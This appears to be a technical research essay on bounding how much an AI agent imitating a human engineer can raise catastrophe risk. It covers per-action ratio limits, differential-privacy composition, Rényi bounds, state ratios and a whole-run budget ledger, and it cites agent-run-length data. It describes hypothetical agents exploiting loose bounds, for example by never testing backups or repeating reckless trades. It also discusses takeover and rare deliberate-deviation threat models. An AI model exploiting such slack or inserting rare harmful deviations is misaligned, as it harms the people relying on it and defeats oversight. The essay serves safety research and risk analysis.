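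The abstract of her paper, which MIRI quotes, describes an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Suppose a milder version picks each day from the top tenth of what a human trader might do. If each day's trades can harm only that day's market, the agent's expected harm over a year is at most 10 times the trader's. But suppose a crash happens when one firm makes the same reckless purchase nine days in a row, and the trader has a 10% chance of making it on any day. The trader would cause a crash in one of every billion nine-day periods. If the purchase always ranks in the top tenth, the agent could cause a crash in every one.

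### What counts as a step

A language model writes a command one token at a time, so a step can be either a token or a command. The choice changes both T and ε but leaves the exponent Tε the same. Suppose a run has 50 commands of 20 tokens each, and nucleus sampling gives a limit of 0.051 nats per token. Counting tokens gives 1,000 steps and a total of 51 nats. Counting commands gives 50 steps, but a command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the limit per command is about 1.03 nats and the total is again 51 nats.

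Grouping therefore gains nothing by itself. A lower exponent requires a tighter limit on the group, proved directly. For example, the company could change the sampler so that it chooses among complete commands:

| Procedure for the 50 commands | ε per command | Exponent for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 at each token | 13.9 | 693 nats |
| Nucleus sampling at each token, threshold 0.95 | 1.03 | 51 nats |
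| Best-of-2 among complete commands | 0.69 | 35 nats |
| Truncation to the top 95% of complete commands | 0.051 | 2.6 nats |

The last row corresponds to a factor of 13 for the whole run. This sampling method is hard to use when there are very many possible commands, because it requires identifying the complete commands that make up the top 95%.

A direct proof can also lower the limit without any change to the sampler. The first token of a command may be a real choice while the others follow almost automatically. If the most probable option at each of the remaining 19 tokens has a probability of 99.9%, nucleus sampling keeps at least 99.9% of the probability and raises that option's probability by at most 0.1%. The limit for the whole command is then 0.07 nats instead of 1.03. But the proof has to cover every command in every history, including commands with unusual file names or arguments,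 where later tokens may be real choices too.

Decisions to do nothing also count. An agent that decides once a second whether to act makes about 2.6 million decisions in a 30-day month, so even an ε of 0.001 per decision allows a total of 2,592 nats. An agent that decides only when an alert arrives makes far fewer decisions, but this lowers the total only if it can't deviate between alerts. The engineer it imitates must also act only on alerts. Otherwise, restricting the agent to alerts removes some of her options, and the company has to include that difference in the bound.

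A value of ε therefore means little without the unit it applies to, such as a command or a day. If an agent issues 200 commands a day, a limit of 0.01 per command allows 2 nats a day, or a factor of 7.4. A limit of 0.01 per day is 200 times stricter, because it applies to each possible sequence of the day's commands as a whole.

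## Tighter accounting when the ratio is bounded in both directions

The agent that never tested the backup reached the limit of e^(Tε) because it never took the only action it disfavoured, so the product contained no ratio below 1. Under a two-sided bound, the agent must still take the actions it disfavours almost as often as the engineer does, and each one lowers the ratio for the whole run.

### How the ratios cancel

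Suppose each of the agent's commands writes a temporary file to one of two disks, A or B. The engineer picks disk A 49.75% of the time, and the agent picks it 50.25% of the time. The ratio is e^0.01 when the agent picks A and e^(−0.01) when it picks B, so the agent just satisfies a two-sided bound with ε = 0.01.

The log ratio of a run is the sum of the log ratios of its commands. Each A adds 0.01 nats and each B subtracts 0.01. Because the agent picks A slightly more often, the average per command is 0.5025 × 0.01 − 0.4975 × 0.01 = 0.00005 nats, or ε²/2, which comes to 0.5 nats over 10,000 commands. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of commands, and here it is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 nat. The log ratio therefore lies between −0.5 and 1.5 nats in about two-thirds of runs, compared with the 100 nats that the simple product allows.

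One run, in which the agent picks disk A 10,000 times in a row, does have a ratio of e^100. The agent does this with probability about 10^-2989. A catastrophe with a baseline probability of one in a billion is far more likely than that, so most of its probability must come from runs with much smaller ratios.

For example, suppose disk A fills up if it receives at least 5,275 of the 10,000 files, and the company then loses its data. The engineer sends 4,975 files there on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so she fills the disk in about one run in a billion. The agent sends 5,025 on average and fills it in about three runs in ten million. Its risk is about 300 times hers, which is a serious increase but far smaller than a factor of e^100.

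The cancellation works for any set of actions because the probabilities add up to 1 for both the agent and the engineer, so the agent must take any probability it adds to some actions from others. If no action can lose more than about 1% of its probability, the losses have to be spread widely, and the agent still takes the actions that lost probability often enough to offset most of the gains.

A loose floor also helps, but much less. With an upper limit of ε = 0.01, the largest possible average log ratio per command is 0.00005 nats if the agent must take every action at least 99% as often as the engineer. It is 0.0005 nats with a floor of 90%, 0.003 with a floor of 50%, and 0.01 with no floor.

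### Advanced composition

Differential privacy is the study of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Its standard definition requires that changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. The same limit applies to undoing the change, so the bound is two-sided: the probability can neither grow nor shrink by more than a factor of e^ε.

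Privacy researchers needed to know how much protection remains after many publications from the same data. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010) addressed this in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, where they proved a result now called advanced composition. The two databases correspond to the agent and the engineer, and the sequence of published answers corresponds to a run. In their model, an adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, much as the servers' responses affect what the agent faces next. The adversary doesn't know which database produced the answers, and for the agent this condition becomes the fairness assumption.

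Their proof first shows that if the log ratio of one step always lies between −ε and ε, its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about ε². It then applies Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum can stray from its expected value even when each term depends on earlier ones. For the agent, the result is

P_π(event) ≤ e^(ε′) P_D(event) + δ,

where ε′ = ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The company can choose any δ between 0 and 1. It covers the unlikely runs in which the log ratio exceeds ε′.

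However, δ brings back an additive guarantee, which is weak for rare events. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) explains that the usual advice in privacy work is to keep δ well below 1/N, where N is the number of people in the database. A δ of one in a million might suit a database of 10,000 people. But with 1,000 commands at ε = 0.01, this δ gives a factor of 5.8 and a limit of 5.8 × 10^-9 + 10^-6. Nearly all of that limit comes from δ, which alone is a thousand times the baseline.

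For a run of this length, δ must therefore be well below p_D. Reducing δ raises ε′ slightly, because ε′ depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm. At δ = 10^-10, the factor rises to 9.5 and the total limit falls to 9.6 × 10^-9. In longer runs the factor is already large, so δ can be larger without adding much to the limit. For 10,000 commands, the best δ is a little over 10^-7, which gives a limit of about 9 × 10^-7.

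In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) calculated the smallest δ that is valid for each factor and constructed a sequence of mechanisms that reaches this limit, so no general theorem can improve on it. Their simplified formula replaces the second term of ε′ with Tε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about half as large when ε is small.

They also note that the total of Tε can't be tightened without some slack in δ. Smith (2025) makes the same point in *Lecture 10*. This is because a guarantee with one fixed factor and no additive term must also cover the run with 10,000 files on disk A, however improbable that run is. To do better, the company must either accept a δ or let the factor depend on how rare the event is.

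### A limit without the additive term

Mironov takes the second course, using Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q and an order α greater than 1, this is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_P[(P/Q)^(α−1)],

where E_P is the average over outcomes drawn from P. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes with large ratios. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio. As α grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. The orders in between measure how often large ratios occur as well as how large they are.

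The derivation first bounds D_α for a single command. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) proved that if the log ratio stays between −ε and ε, then D_α is at most αε²/2 for every order α. Their proof reduces every such case to the worst one, in which the ratio is always either e^ε or e^(−ε), as it is with the two disks. They call a limit proportional to α at every order zero-concentrated differential privacy.

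Next, the divergences of the separate commands add up, provided that all have the same order and that each is the largest possible over all histories. The observations again contribute nothing in a fair environment. So the divergence for the whole run is at most αR, where

R = Tε²/2.

If ε differs between commands, R is half the sum of the squared ε values. Bun and Steinke say that under such a limit, the log ratio resembles a normal distribution with mean R and variance 2R. For 10,000 commands at ε = 0.01, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1, as in the example with the disks.

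The last step turns a divergence into a limit on an event. Mironov uses an inequality that he credits to Langlois and colleagues:

P_π(event) ≤ (e^(D_α) P_D(event))^((α−1)/α).

Write L for ln(1/p_D), which is 20.7 for a baseline of one in a billion. Substituting αR for the divergence and taking logarithms gives

ln P_π(catastrophe) ≤ (1 − 1/α)(αR − L) = αR + L/α − R − L.

This holds for every order above 1, so we can choose the order that makes the right side smallest. The term αR grows with α while L/α shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at α = √(L/R). The right side is then 2√(LR) − R − L, which is −(√L − √R)². The result is

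P_π(catastrophe) ≤ exp(−(√L − √R)²).

The order has to exceed 1, so the formula applies only while R is below L. As R approaches L, the limit approaches 1.

For 10,000 commands at ε = 0.01, R is 0.5 and the best order is about 6.4. The limit is exp(−(4.55 − 0.71)²), or about 4 × 10^-7. This is less than half the limit from advanced composition with the best δ, and it doesn't require choosing a δ.

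Mironov published a looser formula of the same kind, p_D × e^(2ε√(TL)), which gives 9 × 10^-6 here. In his comparisons, advanced composition with an optimal δ consistently gave a tighter bound, as it does in this example. He noted that Bun and Steinke had a smaller constant for the first step. Using that constant produces the tighter formula above.

The method also applies outside privacy. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) use it in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* to bound how much the probability of a rare event can change when a model's parameters change. Replacing the engineer with the agent is a change of this kind.

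### How far the tighter limit reaches

The table compares the simple product with the two-sided formula for ε = 0.01 and a baseline of one in a billion. The last column gives the highest probability that any agent within the two-sided bound could produce.

| Commands | Simple product | Two-sided formula | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 7.3 × 10^-9 | 6.7 × 10^-9 |
| 10,000 | vacuous | 3.8 × 10^-7 | 2.9 × 10^-7 |
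| 100,000 | vacuous | 0.0047 | 0.0023 |
| 415,000 | vacuous | vacuous | 0.67 |

The last column uses an approximation from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which proves a central limit theorem for composition. After many steps with small ε, the worst case becomes equivalent to telling apart two normal distributions, here with means ε√T standard deviations apart. An event with a baseline probability of one in a billion is 6.0 standard deviations above the engineer's average but only 6.0 − ε√T above the worst agent's average, which is 5.0 after 10,000 commands and 2.8 after 100,000. The formula overstates this agent's risk by at most about a factor of two in these rows, so the bound can't be made much tighter without more information about the agent.

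The simple product becomes vacuous after 2,072 commands, when the two-sided formula still gives a limit of 1.7 × 10^-8. The two-sided formula becomes vacuous at T = 2L/ε², or about 414,000 commands at ε = 0.01. That is 2/ε, or 200, times as many commands as with the simple product. Under the two-sided formula, dividing ε by ten makes the permitted run a hundred times as long instead of ten. The company could let the agent issue about 14,000 commands, instead of 690, and still keep the limit below one in a million.

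For very short runs, the simple product gives the smaller limit, because little cancellation can occur in so few steps. With this baseline and a small ε, this holds for the first 41 commands. Both limits are valid, so the company can use whichever is smaller.

The company can lower the limit further if it knows more about how the agent chooses. Mironov found that calculations based on a particular mechanism were tighter than any based only on its ε. The earlier agent, which uses best-of-2 on a random 1% of decisions, has ratios between 0.99 and 1.01. When there are many possible commands, the ratios are spread evenly over that range instead of sitting at the two ends, so the variance of the ratio and R are each a third of their worst-case values. For 10,000 commands, the limit falls from 3.8 × 10^-7 to about 3.5 × 10^-8.

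To use the formula, we need to know something about the baseline risk, p_D, because the factor by which the risk can grow now depends on it. Over 10,000 commands, that factor is about 25 for an event that the engineer would cause in one run in a thousand, 380 for one in a billion and 1,000 for one in a trillion. Mironov considers such a guarantee conceptually weaker than a fixed factor and harder to use, since someone has to estimate the baseline before judging the increase. However, an upper limit on the baseline is enough, because the resulting bound on the risk never falls when p_D rises.

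Because the reduced factor depends on p_D, no single value covers every possible cost of a run. If damage varies in size, the company can apply the formula separately to losses above $10,000, losses above $1 million and so on, with a baseline for each.

### Policies with no lower limit

This formula doesn't apply to quantilizers, nucleus sampling or best-of-n, because their ratios are bounded in only one direction. For the agent that never tested the backup, the ratio was 1.11 for every command it issued, so its Rényi divergence is 0.105 per step at every order. Changing the order therefore can't tighten the bound, which is still the product of the per-step ratios.

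An imitator that asks for help has a similar problem. The one Cohen and colleagues propose gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model. If the engineer never tests backups in even one of those models, the imitator won't choose a test by itself.

If there is even one action that the engineer sometimes takes and the agent never takes in the same situation, the ratio for that action is zero and its logarithm has no lower bound. The company must then either show that this can happen only at certain steps or treat the ratio as bounded in only one direction at every step.

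The floor also applies to the engineer's mistakes. If she deletes the wrong volume once in a thousand times in some situation, an agent with ε = 0.01 must do so at least 0.99 times in a thousand. Training the agent to avoid the mistake altogether would make it safer in that situation but would remove the floor.

A filter outside the agent avoids this conflict. The agent still issues the deletion command at nearly the engineer's rate, so the ratio for that command keeps its lower limit. The filter then blocks the command, and the block counts as an observation. The comparison is fair only if the engineer's commands are subject to the same filter, so p_D has to be her baseline with the filter in place.

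Steps without a floor can still enter the calculation at their full ε, because the Rényi divergence of any order never exceeds the logarithm of the largest ratio. The earlier agent uses best-of-2 for 10 important decisions, which have no floor, and has ε = 0.001 for the other 990. The 10 decisions contribute 6.9 nats, which we subtract from L, leaving 13.8. If the bound on the other 990 is two-sided, they give R = 0.0005. The formula then limits the probability of losing the data to 1.2 × 10^-6, compared with 2.8 × 10^-6 from the simple product. The small steps now add less than 0.2 nats instead of 1, so almost all of the increase comes from the 10 decisions.

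## Judging whether the whole-run guarantee still says anything

Suppose a provider wants to rent the server agent to many companies. To find out how many data losses the guarantee permits in a year, it multiplies three numbers:

number of runs × whole-run factor × baseline probability for a run of that length.

The result is an upper limit on the expected number of losses. The provider compares this limit with the number of losses it will tolerate.

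Suppose its customers start a million runs a year, each of 10,000 commands. The engineer's chance of losing the data at any one command, her hazard, is one in a billion. Her baseline for a whole run is 10,000 times that, or one in 100,000, so a million runs would produce ten losses a year on average even if she did all the work herself. A judge who mistook one in a billion for her risk per run would expect one loss in a thousand years.

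The table gives the limit for the agent. The last column uses the two-sided formula.

| ε per action | Losses a year, one-sided bound | Losses a year, two-sided bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 0.001 | 220,000 | 16 |
| 0.01 | vacuous | 740 |

A bound can become too weak to be useful long before it becomes vacuous. At ε = 0.001, the one-sided bound limits losses to 22% of runs, but that still allows 220,000 losses a year, which no provider would accept.

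If the provider would tolerate 20 losses a year, twice the engineer's number, ε can be at most about 0.00007 with a one-sided bound and 0.0015 with a two-sided one. If it would tolerate only one loss a century, no value of ε is small enough, because the engineer herself would cause more losses than that. Her hazard would have to be at most one in a trillion per command, and lower still to leave room for any deviation by the agent.

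The expected numbers of losses add up across runs whether or not the runs are independent. Copies of the same agent may all make the same mistake on the same day, which would cluster the losses without changing their average number. But if several agents work on the same servers and their combined actions can cause a loss, their commands count as one run. For two agents that issue 10,000 commands each, the exponent in the bound is then 20,000ε.

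### How long agents' runs are

Most interactive sessions are far shorter than 10,000 actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four user prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. At roughly 40 actions a session, ε = 0.01 gives a whole-run factor of only 1.5. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which may include much longer runs.

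Benchmark tasks are somewhat longer. In *Interlock* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, runs averaged 42 tool calls. On the long computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 took about 103 turns and wrote about 225,000 tokens per task. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of business work, the reference solutions averaged 112 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191, mostly because it looked up more information.

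| Run | Steps | Factor at ε = 0.01 per step | ε that keeps the factor at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Claude Code session | 40 actions | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| *Interlock* | 42 tool calls | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 103 turns | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| *BizAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 191 tool calls | 6.8 | 0.01 |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 225,000 output tokens | 10^977 | 0.00001 |

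The first four rows look encouraging, but they require a bound of a few hundredths of a nat on each complete action. In *OSWorld 2.0*, that bound has to cover every command and all the text in a turn. If the developer can prove a bound only for single tokens, the last row applies.

Some runs are longer still. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business, exceed 20 million tokens. Even if the agent wrote only a tenth of these, keeping the whole-run factor to 10 would require an ε of about one in a million per token. An agent that looks after servers permanently has no natural last step, and at 200 commands a day it reaches 10,000 in 50 days.

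The calculation also requires the length of the longest run the provider allows, not the average length. A hard limit on steps would set that length, but it may stop the agent from finishing. *BizAgentBench* applied such limits retrospectively to completed runs. Without a limit, 43.3% of the runs succeeded. Only 26.7% would have succeeded with a limit of twice the reference number of calls, and 0.7% with a limit of 1.2 times that number. An agent that knew about the limit in advance might do better.

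The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. These estimates don't help here because, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out, METR measures length by how long the task would take a human, not by how long the model runs. The number of steps in a run doesn't measure danger either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent, and one of those sent a message to the wrong person.

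### The baseline is an argument, not a measurement

Nobody has watched an engineer long enough to measure a hazard of one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would require three billion commands without a loss. An engineer who issues 200 commands on each of 250 working days a year would need 60,000 years to issue that many.

In practice, someone has to justify the baseline. Data loss might require a fatal command, a colleague who misses it and a backup that fails. The company may have decent estimates of each probability, but multiplying them to get a very small overall risk assumes that the failures are independent. If the colleague relies on the same outdated instructions as the engineer, or the backup sits on the volume that the command deletes, the true risk can be far higher.

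The chance that the argument is wrong can easily add more to the expected risk than the argument's own estimate does. Suppose a judge is 90% confident that the engineer's baseline is one loss in 100,000 runs, and thinks that otherwise it is about one in 1,000. The average is about one in 9,000, so a perfect copy of the engineer would cause an expected 110 losses a year instead of ten. The engineer's records are unlikely to show which rate is right, since ruling out one in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs without a loss, or about 600 years of her work.

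It is also unclear which engineer the baseline describes. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic, and a prompt sets off around ten actions, so the agent acts roughly every four or five seconds. At that pace, 10,000 actions take about twelve and a half hours. Engineers don't work like this. They take breaks, sleep on difficult decisions and notice some of their mistakes the next morning, which helps keep their actual hazard low.

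The provider can compare the agent with the engineer at her usual pace, for which there are at least some records, but the difference in speed can then break the fairness assumption. Or it can compare the agent with an engineer working at the agent's speed, but then her records can't be used to estimate the baseline, which would probably be much higher. An engineer issuing 8,000 commands a day would be exhausted, so a guarantee relative to her may be valid but not very useful.

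### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter, writing in *AI Magazine*, defend the safety of imitation without using any of these numbers. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and "easily distinguishable" from one. Imitation learners are trained to be indistinguishable from people, and an advanced one will probably imitate them well, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would probably not cause extinction.

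The argument leaves open whether the imitator has to be close to humans in each action or over whole runs, and being close in each action doesn't guarantee being close over a whole run. Suppose a judge who sees a single action and the history before it can correctly tell whether a human or the imitator chose it only 50.5% of the time. The imitator could still have a 1% chance at each step of taking an action that no human would ever take. It would then have taken such an action at least once in 63% of runs after 100 steps, and in nearly all runs after 1,000.

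Suppose the judge sees complete runs and is still right only 50.5% of the time. The imitator can then cause a catastrophe at most one percentage point more often than a human would. That supports saying "probably" about a single run, and the argument seems to need this kind of closeness. But the guarantee is additive, so over a million runs it would permit 10,000 more catastrophes than humans would cause.

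An imitator that did something catastrophic in one run in a million would be easy to distinguish from a human only in that run. Tests on any practical number of runs would probably miss it. Cohen and Hutter need the rest of their article to exclude such an imitator, and there they reject particular stories about how one might arise.

One of these stories, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, involves this kind of rare deviation. A predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, imitating human behaviour until they insert a few well-timed mistakes. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor should give more weight to a simpler hypothesis that produces the same data without the beings. If they are right, the broadcast hypothesis gets little weight. They don't estimate how little, so their reply doesn't give a value for ε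 or a whole-run factor.

Their baseline is hypothetical in the same way as the engineer's. No human has taken total control, but none has had a realistic opportunity to, so history provides little evidence about what people would do with abilities they never had. If many fast copies of an imitator had that opportunity, the argument would depend mainly on the second premise, that very few people would accept extinction. This is plausible, but "very few" is a much weaker claim than "one in a billion".

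The conclusion also applies only to imitation learners. Cohen and Hutter say that the risk from these learners stands in "stark contrast" to the risk from reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which they consider serious. Cohen and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models of 2025 as reinforcement learning agents held close to a predictive model, so the argument offers no assurance about a server agent built on one of those language models.

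### One event instead of every event

If the provider cares about one particular event, it needs only the ratio of the agent's probability of that event to the engineer's. This ratio can stay small while the whole-run factor grows without limit.

Suppose the engineer can delete the data only while the database is unlocked. When the database is locked, she has a 1% chance of unlocking it at each step. When it is unlocked, she has a 50% chance of locking it at each step and a one-in-20-million chance of deleting the data. The database is then unlocked about 2% of the time, and her average hazard is about one in a billion per step, as before.

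With ε = 0.1, the agent unlocks a locked database 10.5% more often than the engineer does, and deletes the data from an unlocked one 10.5% more often. It relocks the database at the same rate as she does. The database is therefore unlocked for a 10.3% larger share of the time. The increase is slightly less than 10.5% because there is less locked time in which to unlock it. The agent's hazard of deleting the data is therefore 1.103 × 1.105, or about 1.22, times the engineer's.

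This ratio is almost the same for 100 steps as for 10,000. In the provider's million runs, the agent would cause about 12 losses a year instead of ten.

In one possible run, the agent unlocks and locks the database 5,000 times in a row. Each unlocking contributes a factor of 1.105, so the whole-run factor is e^500, meaning the agent is e^500 times as likely as the engineer to produce this run. Even the two-sided formula is vacuous here, since R is 50 and L is only 11.5.

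The two figures are consistent because e^500 applies to every event, while 1.22 applies only to this one. Suppose a security log overflows after 150 unlockings, and losing the log is also a disaster. The engineer would unlock the database about 98 times in 10,000 steps and would reach 150 unlockings in fewer than one run in a million. The agent would reach 150 more than a hundred times as often. A provider that relies on an event ratio has to name the catastrophe in advance and calculate a new ratio for each further event, so it loses the per-action bound's protection against harms that nobody specified.

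### Ratios of state frequencies

The calculation for the database uses a method from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform from records of another. The standard approach weights each recorded run by the product of its T action ratios. The variance of this product can grow exponentially with run length, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) call the "curse of horizon". In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, they replace the product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state, multiplied by the ratio for one action.

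In their example, the states form a circle. One policy moves clockwise with some fixed probability and otherwise counterclockwise, and the other swaps the two probabilities. The policies' whole runs soon look very different, so the weights for runs vary enormously. But by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is exactly 1.

The same idea gives a bound on damage. Let d_π(s) be the share of steps that the agent spends in state s, and let c(s, a) be the average damage from action a in that state. Then

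average damage per step = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) c(s, a).

If the agent visits each state at most w times as often as the engineer does, and the per-action bound holds, its average damage is at most w·e^ε times hers. For the database, w is 1.103 and e^ε is 1.105, so the factor is again 1.22. The length of the run affects this factor only through w.

A per-action bound doesn't by itself keep the state ratio w small. For the agent that never tests the backup, the relevant state is the number of commands since the last test. After 200 commands, this agent is certain to have gone 200 commands without a test, which the engineer would almost never do. In that state, w is 1.4 billion, the same as the whole-run factor.

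The two examples differ in how long the effects of earlier actions last. Unlocking the database matters for about two steps, because someone has usually locked it again by then, while skipping a backup test matters until somebody runs the test.

A guaranteed reset can limit w. Suppose the provider restores the whole system to the same starting state every night, after 200 commands. Then no state can become more than e^(200ε) times as frequent as under the engineer, which is 7.4 times at ε = 0.01, however many days the run lasts. The one-sided limit for the provider's million runs, which was vacuous without the reset, becomes 74 losses a year. But the nightly reset can't include the customers' data, because the company wants to keep each day's changes, so a mistake that slowly damages the data would still accumulate.

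Using state ratios requires a description of the environment in which the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next and everything that either policy takes into account. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ratio for the whole run is unnecessary when the process has such a state. Otherwise, the best achievable error generally grows exponentially with the length of the run.

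Calling the whole history the state does not satisfy the requirement, as Zhang and Jiang (2025) explain in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*. No two histories of different lengths are the same state, so the state ratio becomes the ratio for the entire sequence again, with the same exponential growth. A language model normally chooses each command based on everything in its context, so a shorter description of the state needs a separate justification.

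*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which state ratios preserve long-run averages but lose information about individual runs. State ratios can therefore capture an event that depends on the order of actions, such as 200 commands in a row without a test, only if the state includes a counter.

The provider also needs information about the states where the damage occurs. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) use state ratios to estimate how an agent would perform before anyone deploys it. They use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the agent often visits but the existing records rarely include. More records of the older policy can't cover situations it never visits, so Li, Bi and Ding add a limited number of targeted trials. These trials improved their estimates in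 two simulated environments and in a driving study with real records. For the server agent, such trials would have to start from half-broken systems that the engineer hardly ever sees, preferably in a copy where mistakes do no harm.

Language models make the gaps worse. Their actions are text of any length, so the policy that produced the records gives near-zero probability to most actions another policy would take, as *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes.

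Even records that cover every state well may not be enough to evaluate another policy if the demonstrator's choices depend on the past. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a corridor with two lanes that look identical. The recorded policy visits each lane at least a third of the time after the first step and gives every action a probability of at least one in six. But it usually passes through a gate that resets the lane and erases the clue needed to evaluate the other policy, which never uses a gate. For a 90% chance of a correct evaluation, the evaluator needs 43 recorded runs for 4-step runs and 143,982 for 24-step runs.

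Jajoo built this corridor as a worst case, but the engineer's records have a similar weakness. She tests the backup so regularly that her records contain almost no long stretches without a test, and the agent spends its time in those stretches. In the corridor, if the evaluator can see the lane after the first step, four recorded runs are enough, whatever the length of the run.

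## Fixing one budget for the whole run

With a per-action bound, the company limits each command and then works out what that allows over a run. It can instead choose the whole-run factor first and make all the commands share it.

The budget, B, is the natural logarithm of the chosen factor, measured in nats. Suppose the baseline probability of losing the data is one in a billion and the company will accept one in ten million. The factor can then be 100, so B is ln 100, or about 4.6.

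### The ledger

The software that runs the agent keeps a running total of ln(π(a|h)/π_D(a|h)) over the commands the agent has issued. The remaining budget, r, is B minus this total. Before each command, the software caps each action's probability at e^r π_D(a|h), for example by clipping. Then the agent picks a command, and the software adds only that command's log ratio to the total.

Suppose a server is slow. The engineer would switch to a standby machine with probability 0.1, and the agent with probability 0.5. If the agent switches, it uses ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 nats, of the budget. Next, the engineer would read the full error log with probability 0.4, and the agent with probability 0.2. If the agent reads the log, 0.69 nats return to the budget, because the engineer is more likely than the agent to read it.

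| Command issued | Engineer's probability | Agent's probability | Change in nats | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of run | | | | 4.60 |
| Switch to standby | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | 2.99 |
| Read the error log | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.69 | 3.68 |
| Rebuild a search index | 0.02 | 0.8 | −3.68 | 0 |

Without a limit, the agent would have rebuilt the index with probability 0.9. The engineer would rebuild it only 2% of the time, and the 3.68 nats left in the budget at that point allow the agent to be at most about 40 times as likely as the engineer to do so. The software therefore lowers the agent's probability to about 0.8.

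If the agent had issued some other command at that point, it would typically have gained about 1.57 nats and had 5.25 left, more than it started with. Having more than the starting budget means the agent is less likely than the engineer to produce the run up to that point, so it can deviate more later without weakening the guarantee.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. No permitted command can push the running total above B, so the total is at most B at the end of every possible run. In a fair environment the observation terms cancel, and the ratio between the agent's and the engineer's probabilities for a run is e raised to that total. Therefore

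P_π(run) ≤ e^B P_D(run)

for every run, and adding this up over the runs in any event gives

P_π(event) ≤ e^B P_D(event).

The argument doesn't depend on T, so the same limit applies to a run of ten commands or ten million. The agent always has a permitted policy, because copying the engineer uses none of the budget.

The rule is no stricter than it has to be, because any policy that keeps every complete run within a factor of e^B of the engineer's probability already obeys it. The probability of a partial run is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete runs that begin with it, so every partial run is also within a factor of e^B, which is the condition the ledger enforces.

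The ledger needs the engineer's probability for each command. If the software gets those probabilities from a model of her, the budget limits only the agent's distance from that model.

### When the budget runs out

Once the agent has used up the budget, the limit is the same as at ε = 0, so the agent has to copy the engineer exactly. Every later ratio is 1, so nothing returns to the budget, and the agent has to keep copying the engineer until the end of the run.

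With one budget for the whole run, the agent that never tested the backup can't keep skipping the test. Each of its commands uses 0.105 nats of the budget and none restores any, so after about 43 commands it has to start testing backups as often as the engineer does. Its chance of losing the data over 200 commands falls from certainty to about 7 in 100 million, which is 100 times the engineer's.

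The ledger rarely affects an agent whose deviations are small and go in both directions. In the earlier example with two disks, a budget of 4.6 nats would run out after 460 commands if each command used the full 0.01 nats. The average net use is only 0.00005 nats per command, so the budget lasts about 92,000 commands on average. It runs out in only about four of every 100,000 runs of 10,000 commands.

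Those few runs include the ones that matter, in which disk A fills up. That happens after 5,275 files, when the running total would be 5.5 nats, so the agent has to start copying the engineer before then. The ledger reduces the agent's risk of filling the disk from about 300 times the engineer's to at most 100 times. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath's result that Tε can't be tightened without some slack still holds for the original agent. The ledger avoids this limit by changing what the agent does in improbable runs.

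Switching to a copy of the engineer partway through a run also creates a problem, because by then the agent may have half moved a database by a method she would never have used. The guarantee then depends on knowing what she would do next, but the company has no records of her in that situation.

### Even and adaptive spending

The simplest plan is to divide the budget B evenly over the T commands, so that each gets ε = B/T. For 1,000 commands and B = 4.6, ε is 0.0046. But the company has to know T in advance, and most of the budget goes to commands where deviating achieves nothing.

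Suppose a job's success depends on one decision that the engineer gets right 1% of the time. Spreading the budget evenly over all 1,000 commands raises that to about 1.005%. An agent that copies her on the other 999 commands can use the whole budget on this one and get it right every time. If success instead depends on ten decisions, and she gets each right 63% of the time, using 0.46 nats on each makes all ten nearly certain. The agent may learn which kind of job it has only after it starts.

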